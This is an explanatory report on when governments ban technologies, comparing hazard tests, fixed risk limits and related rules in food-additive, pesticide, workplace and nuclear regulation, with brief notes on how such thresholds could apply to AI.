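# When to Prohibit a Technology: Precautionary, Risk-Limit and Cost-Benefit Thresholds, and How They Could Apply to AI

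## What a threshold for prohibiting a technology is

A prohibition threshold is a condition that justifies banning or halting a technology. Governments have set such conditions for food dyes, pesticides, asbestos, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors, and some legislators now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws ban a substance as soon as tests show it can cause cancer. Others require the regulator to consider how likely the harm is, what a ban would cost, or whether the harm can be ruled out. In a few countries, voters or parliaments have rejected a technology regardless of its estimated risk.

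A country may therefore forbid a small risk and permit a larger one. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (Williams, 1987), a US federal appeals court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not approve the dye Orange No. 17 for cosmetics, although a panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion at worst. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors with a higher estimated risk. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) models a rare scenario at a two-reactor plant, in which a large earthquake causes both reactors and their spent fuel pools to release radioactive material. Multiplying the frequency of each listed variant by the matching chance of a fatal cancer within ten miles, and adding up the results, gives a risk of about 5.5 in 100 billion per year of operation. From this scenario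 alone, someone living near the plant would face about as much risk in one year as the dye posed over a lifetime. Ordinary accidents at a single reactor contribute substantially more.

The comparison is rough. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) modeled a licensed, operating plant as it stood in 2012, and they warn that the model does not reflect the plant today. The dye figure counts cancers under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, while the reactor figure counts deaths. The contrast also does not hold for every banned dye. The same ruling covered Red No. 19, whose lifetime risk of 1 in 9 million is well above the figure for the earthquake scenario.

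Both outcomes follow from the legal tests the agencies applied, not from arithmetic errors. The dye law required the FDA to decide only whether the substance caused cancer in people or animals. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to decide whether a plant gives "adequate protection" to the public, a phrase Congress left undefined.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, regardless of exposure. Risk is the probability of a harm together with its size. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk in nearly the same way in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They note that some management standards now count good outcomes as part of "risk" too, but that in setting limits the word normally covers only harm, and benefits are considered when someone chooses how much risk to accept.

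Assessors get from a hazard to a risk in four steps, which Williams takes from a 1983 report of the National Research Council:

1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause the health effect at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the effect change with the amount?
3. Exposure assessment: how much do people actually encounter?
4. Risk characterisation: what kind of risk follows, and how large is it?

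For Orange No. 17, the first step produced the finding that the dye caused cancer in laboratory animals, and the last produced the risk estimate of 1 in 19 billion. A law based on hazard alone requires only the first step. The later steps require assumptions wherever data are lacking, and Williams accepts that choosing among them is partly a matter of policy. A risk estimate therefore combines measurement and judgement, even when it is a single precise-looking number.

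Uncertainty here means that nobody can give a well-founded probability. When the NRC drew up numerical safety goals for reactors in 1983, it left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. It did not conclude that the risks were small, and it said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. Uncertainty differs from imprecision because it leaves a regulator with no estimate to compare with a limit, whereas an imprecise estimate can still be compared. For reactor accidents, the NRC does have estimates, and it compares their mean with its goals while also considering how wide the range around the mean is.

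### Forms of prohibition

The mildest form of prohibition is refusing a licence. A colour additive may enter the US market only after the FDA publishes a rule listing it for particular uses, so a refusal stops the product before anyone depends on it. A restriction bars some uses and leaves others open. For example, the FDA had meant to list the two dyes only for externally applied cosmetics.

A suspension halts something already under way, usually while someone investigates or repairs it. If the halt is meant to end on a stated date or when a stated condition is met, it is a moratorium. A moratorium whose condition nobody could meet is effectively a ban. A phase-out sets an end date and lets existing plants or stocks run down until then, which spreads the cost over years but leaves the risk in place for as long. The broadest form of prohibition is a ban on a whole class of technology, including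 versions nobody has built yet.

Some of these forms are harder to reverse than others. A refused applicant can reapply with better data, and a suspended plant can restart. But an industry that has closed, lost its staff and scrapped its equipment may not return even if the evidence against it turns out to be wrong. Evidence that would justify a six-month suspension may therefore not justify a phase-out.

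Many thresholds in regulation trigger something less than a prohibition. Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure from other industries in which a company whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. The activity stops only while the safeguards are inadequate. Work on AI has produced two substitutes for a risk estimate. A capability threshold is an ability of an AI system, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training that brings a system under a rule. For example, the European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) as posing systemic risk, and puts extra duties on their providers without banning the models. Koessler and colleagues regard compute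 as the easiest of these quantities to measure but the worst indicator of risk, suitable only for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

### One product or a whole technology

When a regulator bans one product, users usually switch to a similar one. The ban's cost and safety benefit are therefore only the differences between the two products, and the substitute can be less safe. Williams gives the example of a manufacturer who is barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million and instead chooses a non-carcinogenic dye that is toxic in another way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

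A ban on a technology also removes its close variants, so people must use a different technology or go without. Anyone who proposes to close nuclear reactors therefore has to say what will supply the electricity. Coal is one alternative, and in 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. Under the NRC's own goals, the risks to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways of generating electricity.

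Banning a class of products also requires different evidence from banning a single one. The tests on Orange No. 17 were done on the same substance that the law then excluded. To ban a class, a legislature has to draw conclusions about untested members from tested ones, and it has to define the class by some feature, such as an ingredient, a method of production or an ability. A definition that is too wide covers harmless things, and one that is too narrow can be evaded with a small redesign. The difficulty is greatest when no member of the class exists yet. The most important example later in this report is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, and the bills that would ban it define it differently.

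The law on dyes lies between the two. Its cancer provision, the Delaney Clause, is a general rule about every colour additive that causes cancer, but it takes effect on each additive separately, after tests of that additive.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to show either danger or safety, and it decides the outcome whenever evidence is missing. For example, an untested dye stays off the market if the law excludes dyes until their makers show that they are safe, but the same untested dye goes on sale if the law admits dyes until a regulator shows that they are dangerous.

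US law prohibits colour additives unless the government has determined that they are safe, as the Department of Justice summarised the scheme in a filing on the dye case. Under the Delaney Clause, which is part of that scheme, a finding that an additive causes cancer is enough to prohibit it. Without such a finding, the additive must still be shown to be safe in other respects before it can be listed.

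Whether a product can stay on sale while its safety is still unproven can matter as much as the formal rule, because a duty to prove safety protects nobody during that time. The FDA, for example, had kept ten colour additives in use under "provisional" listings. Several of them were found to cause cancer in laboratory animals, and the advocacy group Public Citizen went to court over the delay.

Lawmakers must also choose how much proof to require. Nobody can prove that something carries no risk, so a law that required such proof would ban everything. Reactor licensing has required "reasonable assurance" that a plant can run without undue risk, and for the first two decades regulators gave that assurance without calculating the remaining risk. Placing the burden of proof on a company gives it a reason to pay for safety tests, which it has a reason to avoid if it may sell until someone else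 shows danger. Some statements of the precautionary principle, which holds that a government may act against serious harm before the science is settled, expressly shift the burden to whoever proposes the activity.

### Units of risk

Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills one exposed person, per year or per lifetime. Chemical regulators tend to use lifetimes, and nuclear regulators years. If the annual chance *p* stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance *P* over *n* years is

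P = 1 − (1 − p)^n, and so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For small risks, dividing the total risk by the number of years is accurate enough. A one-in-a-million risk over a 70-year lifetime is about 1.4 in 100 million a year. For larger risks, division gives too low a figure. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year rather than 1%, and a 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year rather than 5%. If the risk changes over the period, as it might with a technology that is developing quickly, the annual figure is only an average.

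Core damage frequency is the estimated chance that a reactor core suffers serious damage per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. In 1983 the NRC adopted a design objective that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If 100 reactors ran exactly at that level, the chance of at least one melt would be about 1% a year and about 26% over thirty years.

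Those figures give the chance of an accident somewhere in the fleet. The risk to one person also depends on how likely the accident is to kill them. The most frequent variant in the earthquake model of Cooper and colleagues has a frequency of 1.15 in 100 million per year of operation. If it happened, someone within ten miles would have a chance of about 1.7 in 1,000 of dying of cancer as a result. Multiplying the two gives an individual risk from that variant of about 1.9 in 100 billion a year.

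Other industries express risk limits in different units. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For someone who flies 100 hours a year, that comes to one in 10 million a year. The total harm also depends on how many people are exposed. If 300 million people each face a lifetime risk of one in a million, about 300 cases would be expected over 70 years, or about four a year.

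A limit also differs from an estimate of the actual risk. When the NRC studied selected accident scenarios at particular plants, it found cancer risks "significantly smaller" than its safety goal. Quoting the goal as the risk of living near a reactor would overstate it.

### Five tests

Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, group US statutes partly by the test they apply: a bright line of zero risk in the Delaney Clause, protection of health in the Clean Air Act, and a balance of risks and benefits in the main laws on toxic substances and pesticides. The first three rows of the table roughly match these groups. The other two rows cover bans based on unproven harm and bans based on a public vote.

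| Test | What triggers the ban | Who must prove what | Whether benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard test | A finding that the thing can cause a named harm, such as cancer | The regulator must find the hazard; nobody has to show how large the risk is | No |
| Risk limit | An estimated risk above a fixed number | Under licensing, the applicant must show a risk below the number; otherwise the regulator must show one above it | Only in choosing the number |
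| Cost-benefit test | Expected harm avoided is worth more than the benefits lost | Usually the regulator must estimate both | Yes, directly |
| Precautionary test | Serious harm is plausible but unproven | Whoever wants the ban must show that the harm is plausible; in strong versions the developer must then show safety | In some versions |
| Public refusal | Voters or a legislature decide not to bear the risk | Nobody has to prove a level of risk | As much as the voters or legislators choose |

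A single body of law may contain several of these tests. The statute on colour additives applies a hazard test to cancer, but for every other danger the FDA weighs several factors, including probable exposure. In 1983 the NRC paired its numerical goals with a cost-benefit guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) that a safety improvement would avert. It intended its staff to use the guideline mainly when a plant missed one of the goals.

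## Banning on evidence of hazard alone: food additives and pesticides

A hazard test saves a regulator work because it requires only the first step of a risk assessment. In 2022 advocacy groups petitioned the FDA to ban Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye. Commenters asked the agency to consider alternatives to a ban and to convene an advisory committee. The FDA refused both requests in its order in the Federal Register (2025) because it had found that the dye caused cancer in rats, and under the law that finding alone required a ban.

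Hazard tests also make decisions predictable, because a manufacturer knows in advance which findings will get a product banned. Without such tests, approval can depend on political bargaining. According to *Cut-off criteria*, an account of European pesticide law by the campaign group PAN Europe, even a carcinogen could once be approved if enough national representatives voted for it.

Finally, a hazard test gives interested parties less to dispute. When the FDA tried to approve Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, it relied on two risk assessments, one of them produced by the cosmetics trade association that wanted the dyes on the market. Under a hazard test, the only scientific question is whether the substance causes the harm. People still argue over that, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Simpson v. Young*, where advocacy groups used an animal study to challenge the FDA's approval of another dye, Blue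 No. 2. But they did not have to argue about how much of the dye people swallow or how to convert a rat's dose into a human one.

### How the Delaney Clause works

The best-known hazard test is the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 for food additives and extended to colours in 1960. The FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. Congressman Delaney told a House hearing that this had opened the door to carcinogens and that the door should be "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

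The clause takes effect in four steps:

1. A company may not use an additive until the agency has issued a regulation permitting that use.
2. The agency reviews the cancer studies and decides whether the tests were appropriate. If people will swallow the additive, a study in which animals ate it counts directly.
3. The agency decides whether the additive has been shown to "induce cancer in man or animal".
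4. If it has, the agency must refuse the regulation, or revoke it if one already exists.

The agency uses scientific judgement in the second and third steps and has none to use in the fourth.

Congress chose this design because scientists did not yet know how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, told the House committee that without this knowledge, an agency would have no basis for exercising discretion. He added that people already encountered some carcinogens unavoidably, which made it more important not to add others on purpose. If scientists later found a way to set safe doses, he said, the government would ask Congress for the authority to do so.

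The clause has limits. The legal definition of a food additive excludes substances that experts generally recognise as safe, so many ordinary ingredients are exempt. Another court let the FDA approve Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. In 1962 Congress exempted animal drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogen that may leave no detectable residue in meat, according to the Medical and Public Health Law Site.

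### The attempt to exempt negligible risks

In 1986 the FDA tried to read an exception for trivial risks into the colour clause. It called the estimated lifetime risks from Orange No. 17 (1 in 19 billion) and Red No. 19 (1 in 9 million) "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed to exempt any additive with a lifetime risk below one in a million. It relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, under which courts assume a law does not cover trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid".

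In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams accepted the estimates for the sake of argument and agreed that the risks were trivial. Someone who ate one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted level of aflatoxin (a natural mould toxin), would run a lifetime risk of one in a million, and Red No. 19 posed about a ninth of that. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", for three main reasons:

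- **The wording.** A colour that induces cancer "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed."
- **The neighbouring provision.** Congress left out of the cancer clause the factors, such as probable exposure, that the FDA weighs for other dangers.
- **The history.** Expert witnesses had proposed letting the FDA approve minute amounts of a carcinogen after a scientific review. The House committee rejected the idea because it would weaken the clause.

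The FDA had also argued for a new definition of "induce cancer" that made it a regulatory judgement, so a dye could cause tumours in rats without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this too, because it would have introduced the same exception at an earlier step.

Williams did not think Congress had been irrational. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, thought colours had little value, and expected to correct the law if it went wrong. Under those conditions, a strict rule is easier to defend than it would be for a product people need.

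### Pesticides leave the clause

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar exception for pesticides, which have clearer benefits. In 1988 it found that benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin were carcinogens but kept regulations allowing their residues in some processed foods, such as mancozeb on raisins and in cereal bran and flour. The EPA generally treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less as negligible, according to a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO (1994).

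In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit set the decision aside in 1992. The food clause was nearly identical to the colour clause, and the EPA could hardly argue that Congress had not meant the food clause to cover pesticides, since the main reason for it was a pesticide, Aramite. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that, according to EPA officials, at least 32 pesticides might face bans.

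The ruling showed that the law could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on fresh tomatoes but prohibit it in tomato paste. Regulators could permit such a pesticide on raw food by setting a maximum residue. That residue could also remain in processed food unless processing concentrated it above the raw-food limit, in which case the Delaney Clause applied. In its defence, the EPA cited the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). According to the court's summary, the study suggested that concentration during processing had little to do with the actual cancer risk, so the clause might bar one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed legal. The court replied that only Congress could change the scheme.

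In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the legal category of food additives. For both raw and processed food, the act required a reasonable certainty that people's combined exposure to a residue will cause no harm, so regulators now had to consider dose. The Delaney Clause no longer applies to pesticide residues, but it still covers food additives, colours and animal drugs.

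### Red No. 3

In January 2025, the FDA banned Red No. 3 from food and medicines taken by mouth, although it said the evidence did not support claims that the dye put people at risk (FDA, 2025). High doses caused thyroid tumours in male rats by disturbing their hormones, but the FDA said this mechanism does not occur in humans. Studies in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had found no such cancers.

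In its Federal Register order, the FDA estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose that did not cause the relevant hormone effects in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times as much. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, which does not match its own figures. The FDA concluded that the dye met the general safety standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but it revoked the listings "as a matter of law" because the clause made the positive rat studies decisive.

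Supporters saw the ban as ending an inconsistency. The FDA had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, but an older, permanent listing kept it legal in food. Peter Lurie, president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, complained that the dye had been illegal in lipstick but legal in children's candy (Caler, 2025, *FDA Bans the Use of Red 3 Dye in Food*).

The delay also weakens the claim that hazard tests are fast. Thirty-five years passed between the two decisions, although both relied on evidence of tumours in rats. The legal question was simple once the FDA took up the petition, but someone had to make the agency consider it. The order then gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to change their recipes and drug manufacturers until January 2028.

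The clause is still in use. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would stop allowing methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. It cited cancer in laboratory animals, according to Food Ingredients First's *US FDA revokes authorizations for solvent uses in natural food color manufacturing*.

### The European cut-off criteria

European pesticide law combines hazard tests with limited exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) sets "cut-off criteria" for the active substances in pesticides. As adopted, it rules out several groups:

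- **Mutagens** (substances that cause heritable genetic damage) in category 1A or 1B, the categories for known and presumed hazards. Low exposure is no excuse.
- **Carcinogens and substances toxic to reproduction** in category 1A or 1B, and substances that disrupt hormones in ways that may harm people. Regulators may approve these only if human exposure is negligible.
- **Substances that persist and accumulate in the environment.** One criterion covers a substance that is persistent, accumulates in living things and is toxic. It counts as persistent if, for example, half of it remains in seawater after 60 days.

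Exposure counts as "negligible" only if users apply the product in a closed system or in some other way that prevents human contact, and residues in food do not exceed a low default limit. A low calculated cancer risk is not enough. The exception still leaves room for argument. Six years after the law passed, officials were drafting the European Commission's *Technical guidance on the interpretation of points 3.6.3 to 3.6.5* (2015) to explain what negligible exposure meant.

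In a risk-based decision, the EPA accepted that mancozeb caused cancer but let its uses continue because the estimated risk from residues was small. Under the European criteria, a low risk estimate would not be enough to approve a pesticide in carcinogen category 1A or 1B. The applicant would have to show that people had almost no exposure to it. The European test still excludes fewer carcinogens than the Delaney Clause. It does not exclude substances in category 2, for suspected carcinogens, on cancer grounds, whereas a finding of cancer in one kind of animal is enough for a ban under the clause.

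The same European regulation uses a risk-based test for other poisons. Regulators set an acceptable daily intake with a safety margin of at least 100. If animals show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, the acceptable intake for people can be at most 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. The substance may stay on the market if exposure remains low enough and it meets the other criteria. Regulators do not make this calculation for a carcinogen above the cut-off.

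The EU can also waive some of the cut-offs to meet farmers' needs. According to a European Parliament summary, it can approve a substance for up to five years if the substance is necessary to control a serious danger to plant health and nothing else will work. This exception excludes carcinogens in category 1A and those in category 1B with no threshold, meaning no dose below which they are harmless. European law therefore still applies Flemming's reasoning to the carcinogens that best fit it.

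### Dose, substitutes and saccharin

Critics object that a hazard test ignores dose, and their standard example is the artificial sweetener saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. Later research traced the tumours to particles that form in rats' urine at very high doses and irritate the bladder. Human urine does not react the same way. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected human carcinogens.

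Defenders reply that high doses are necessary because animal studies are small. If a substance gives one in 1,000 animals cancer at an ordinary dose, a test on 50 animals would produce 0.05 extra cases on average, and researchers would almost certainly miss the effect. The same risk in a million people would cause 1,000 cases. Raising the dose makes the effect visible, but it can also produce effects that never occur at lower doses. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for substances that damage DNA directly. Williams noted that both theory and evidence suggested that chemicals that start a cancer have no safe threshold, but that chemicals that only promote its growth do. The Delaney Clause treats both kinds alike, and Red No. 3 probably does not damage DNA.

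The other objection is that the clause doesn't let a regulator compare the risks of a substance with those of its likely substitutes. Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the US market in 1977, because the FDA had already banned cyclamate, its main rival. Banning saccharin too would have pushed many people, including diabetics, to use sugar or go without. William Reilly, then head of the EPA, similarly complained that *Les v. Reilly* might lead farmers to replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

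Bans based on hazard alone are easier to defend for food dyes than for sweeteners or pesticides. A replacement dye must still pass the FDA's general safety review, which limits how dangerous it can be, and if no replacement exists, the public loses only a shade of colour. With sweeteners and pesticides, the alternative may be sugar, a lost crop or an older chemical. European law deals with part of this problem. For pesticides that pass the hazard cut-offs but still cause concern, regulators may require a substitute only if it poses significantly less risk and works without major practical or economic disadvantages. They make no such comparison when they apply the cut-offs.

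Defenders can also point out that Congress has corrected the clause when its results were unacceptable. In 1977 it blocked the saccharin ban with a moratorium and required a warning label instead, which it dropped in 2000. It had already made an exception for DES, and it made another for pesticides in 1996. But those products had millions of users or a large industry behind them, and Orange No. 17 had neither. The court suggested in 1987 that the time for Congress to act "may well have arrived", but the colour clause still has no exception for trivial risks. After the Red No. 3 decision, Coneski and Rainer (2025) called for new wording that would let the FDA use all the available science.

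## Banning above a fixed level of risk: carcinogens and nuclear reactors

Under a lifetime risk limit of one in a million, the dye Orange No. 17 would have stayed on sale, because regulators applying such a limit consider dose as well as hazard. They may allow a strong carcinogen that people rarely encounter but ban a weaker one that people breathe every day.

One argument for a limit is that it protects each person equally. Suppose ten people live beside a factory that gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from its emissions every year, while a million people drink water that gives each of them a 1 in 100 million chance. Both sources cause one death per century on average. A regulator who counts only expected deaths would treat them alike, and might not require the factory to install a filter if it were expensive. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person would rule out the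 factory's current risk, even though only ten people bear it.

A limit also helps a regulator treat similar risks alike, and it settles what is acceptable before anyone has money at stake in a particular case. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds set beforehand discourage motivated reasoning about how much risk to accept and make it more likely that someone acts on the estimate. They also note the drawback that a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. The dispute may then move from how much risk is acceptable to how large the risk is.

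### The benzene ruling

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, and it banned skin contact with most liquids containing benzene. OSHA's general policy for carcinogens required employers to reduce exposure as far as was feasible, since nobody could identify a safe dose. This was close to a hazard test, except that it took feasibility into account.

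In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down. The law required OSHA to make workplaces safe, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" under the existing one. OSHA had argued that industry should have to prove that some level of benzene was safe. Stevens instead put the burden of proof on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

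Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene carries a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He called the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

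Later readers have sometimes treated the markers as legal limits, but only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion. The two markers also measure different things, the risk from a single drink and the risk from a habit. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 7,800, which is higher than the lifetime risk the EPA later adopted as its normal ceiling for air pollutants.

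The risk implied by the industry's own evidence fell between the markers. An industry witness testified that exposure at current levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA refused to rely on the figure and pointed to a study of more heavily exposed workers that found seven excess leukaemia deaths among about 600 people over 25 years. The court faulted OSHA for making no finding of significant risk, and did not decide whether 1 in 2,000 would have been enough. In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, OSHA made that finding and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

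Justice William Rehnquist voted against the rule for another reason. He thought Congress had avoided its responsibility to choose between "balancing statistical lives and industrial resources" and putting human life above everything short of massive disruption to an industry. His objection applies to many risk limits, because science can help estimate a risk, but someone with authority still has to decide how much of it people should bear.

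### Vinyl chloride and the two-step rule

The EPA made a different mistake with vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC plastic. Its 1976 rule required factories to cut emissions to the level the best available technology could reach, without deciding whether that level was safe. The agency reasoned that a complete ban on emissions would close much of the industry, at a cost "grossly disproportionate" to the remaining risk. When the court asked at oral argument about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could allow 99 if going lower was not feasible and the cost was grossly disproportionate.

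The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The Clean Air Act required "an ample margin of safety", and the court split the EPA's decision into two steps. The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, looking only at health. It could then tighten the standard to allow for scientific uncertainty, and at this step it could consider cost and feasibility. An acceptable risk could be above zero, since people accept some risk when they drive or breathe city air. But if the EPA found the risk unacceptable at every level of emissions above zero, it had to set the limit at zero, which would amount to a ban.

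The D.C. Circuit allowed a margin because the risk from small doses is uncertain. Regulators often estimate it by drawing a straight line down from the effects of large doses. Such a line shows some risk at every dose above zero "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge", and the true risk could be higher or lower.

Neither ruling applies to every carcinogen. Three days after the vinyl chloride decision, the same court upheld the EPA's recommended level of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in drinking water. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court held that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not require a finding of significant risk. The recommended levels were targets that water companies did not have to meet, so a level of zero was easier to accept for drinking water than for a factory.

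Travis (1988) reported that benzene was the first carcinogen the EPA regulated after the vinyl chloride ruling. The agency proposed four ways to define acceptable risk. One was to judge each case separately. Another capped cancers in the whole population at one a year. The other two capped the lifetime risk of the most exposed person, at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

In its final rule, in 1989, the EPA used both individual risk figures. It would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, calculated as if that person spent 70 years at the most polluted spot near the plant. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of about 1 in a million, taking account of cost and feasibility.

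If a plant gave its most exposed neighbour a lifetime risk of 5 in 10,000, the operator would normally have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 10,000 whatever the cost, and to stop the emissions if no control could achieve this. Whether the operator had to reduce it further, to 1 in 100,000, would depend partly on the cost. The EPA described the 1 in 10,000 limit as a presumption, so the agency could depart from it where, for example, the risk estimate was especially uncertain. Congress left this interpretation in place when it rewrote the law on air pollutants in 1990.

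### The British tolerability scheme

British regulators also use two risk limits, but they impose a legal duty for risks that fall between them. The Health and Safety Executive published the scheme in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. For a member of the public, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, because they know about the risk and are paid to take it.

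Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine collapse. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if it can prove that the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 50,000 chance of death every year. A new filter would halve the risk, so over 30 years it would prevent 0.3 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £600,000. A filter that cost £1 million would fail a simple cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to install it, because the cost is less than twice the benefit and a regulator might not call that grossly disproportionate.

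Under a single limit, a company has no reason to make cheap improvements once it has met the limit. The scheme avoids this problem but is less predictable. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that British nuclear regulation relies less on numbers than regulation in some other countries, and that the Office for Nuclear Regulation has to judge each plant individually. Two similar plants may therefore end up with different safeguards.

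The British and American schemes both use a figure of 1 in 10,000, but the British figure is per year and the EPA's is per lifetime. Someone exposed at the British upper limit for 70 years would have about a 1 in 140 chance of dying from that exposure. Spread over 70 years, the EPA's figure is about 1.4 in a million per year, close to the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable.

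### Individual and societal risk

A limit on individual risk does not show how many people one accident could kill. The table compares two imaginary plants, each with 10,000 equally exposed neighbours.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of an accident | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

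The plants score the same on both of the usual measures, yet most people would probably worry more about Plant B. To capture the difference, regulators draw a frequency-fatality curve, which gives the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. They can set a limit that falls as *N* rises. If the limit is F = 0.01/N, both plants are exactly on it. If the limit is F = 0.01/N², the slope used in Dutch land-use planning, it allows an accident that kills 1,000 people only once in 100 million years. Plant B then exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000.

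In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a milder adjustment: raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. Plant B would then be about four times as bad as Plant A. The committee wanted to encourage designers to reduce the largest accidents.

People who favour giving more weight to deaths in large accidents argue that a disaster does damage beyond the deaths themselves, such as destroying a whole community and the hospitals that would have treated the injured. Critics respond that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies with 999 others. If a regulator spends more to prevent each death in a large accident, it has less money to prevent deaths in small ones.

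### The NRC's safety goals

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the NRC to state how safe a reactor should be. The committee's 1980 trial proposal resembled the British scheme, with an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. For delayed cancer deaths, it proposed an upper limit of 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which was the bottom of the range it gave for coal, and a goal of fewer than two. The NRC's final policy, adopted in 1986, kept goals but left out the upper limits.

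The policy aims for people near a plant to bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" and for nuclear power to be no riskier to society than competing ways of generating electricity. The NRC defined "no significant additional risk" as adding no more than 0.1% to the risks that people already face. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%.

In the 1980s, accidents of all kinds killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed roughly 2 in 1,000. The goals follow directly:

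Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The NRC applies the goal for prompt death to an average person within one mile of the plant boundary, where the danger is greatest. If nobody lives there, the analyst has to assume that someone does. For cancer deaths, the NRC averages the risk over everyone within ten miles. It had originally proposed 50 miles, which would have made the goal easier to meet because distant residents would have lowered the average.

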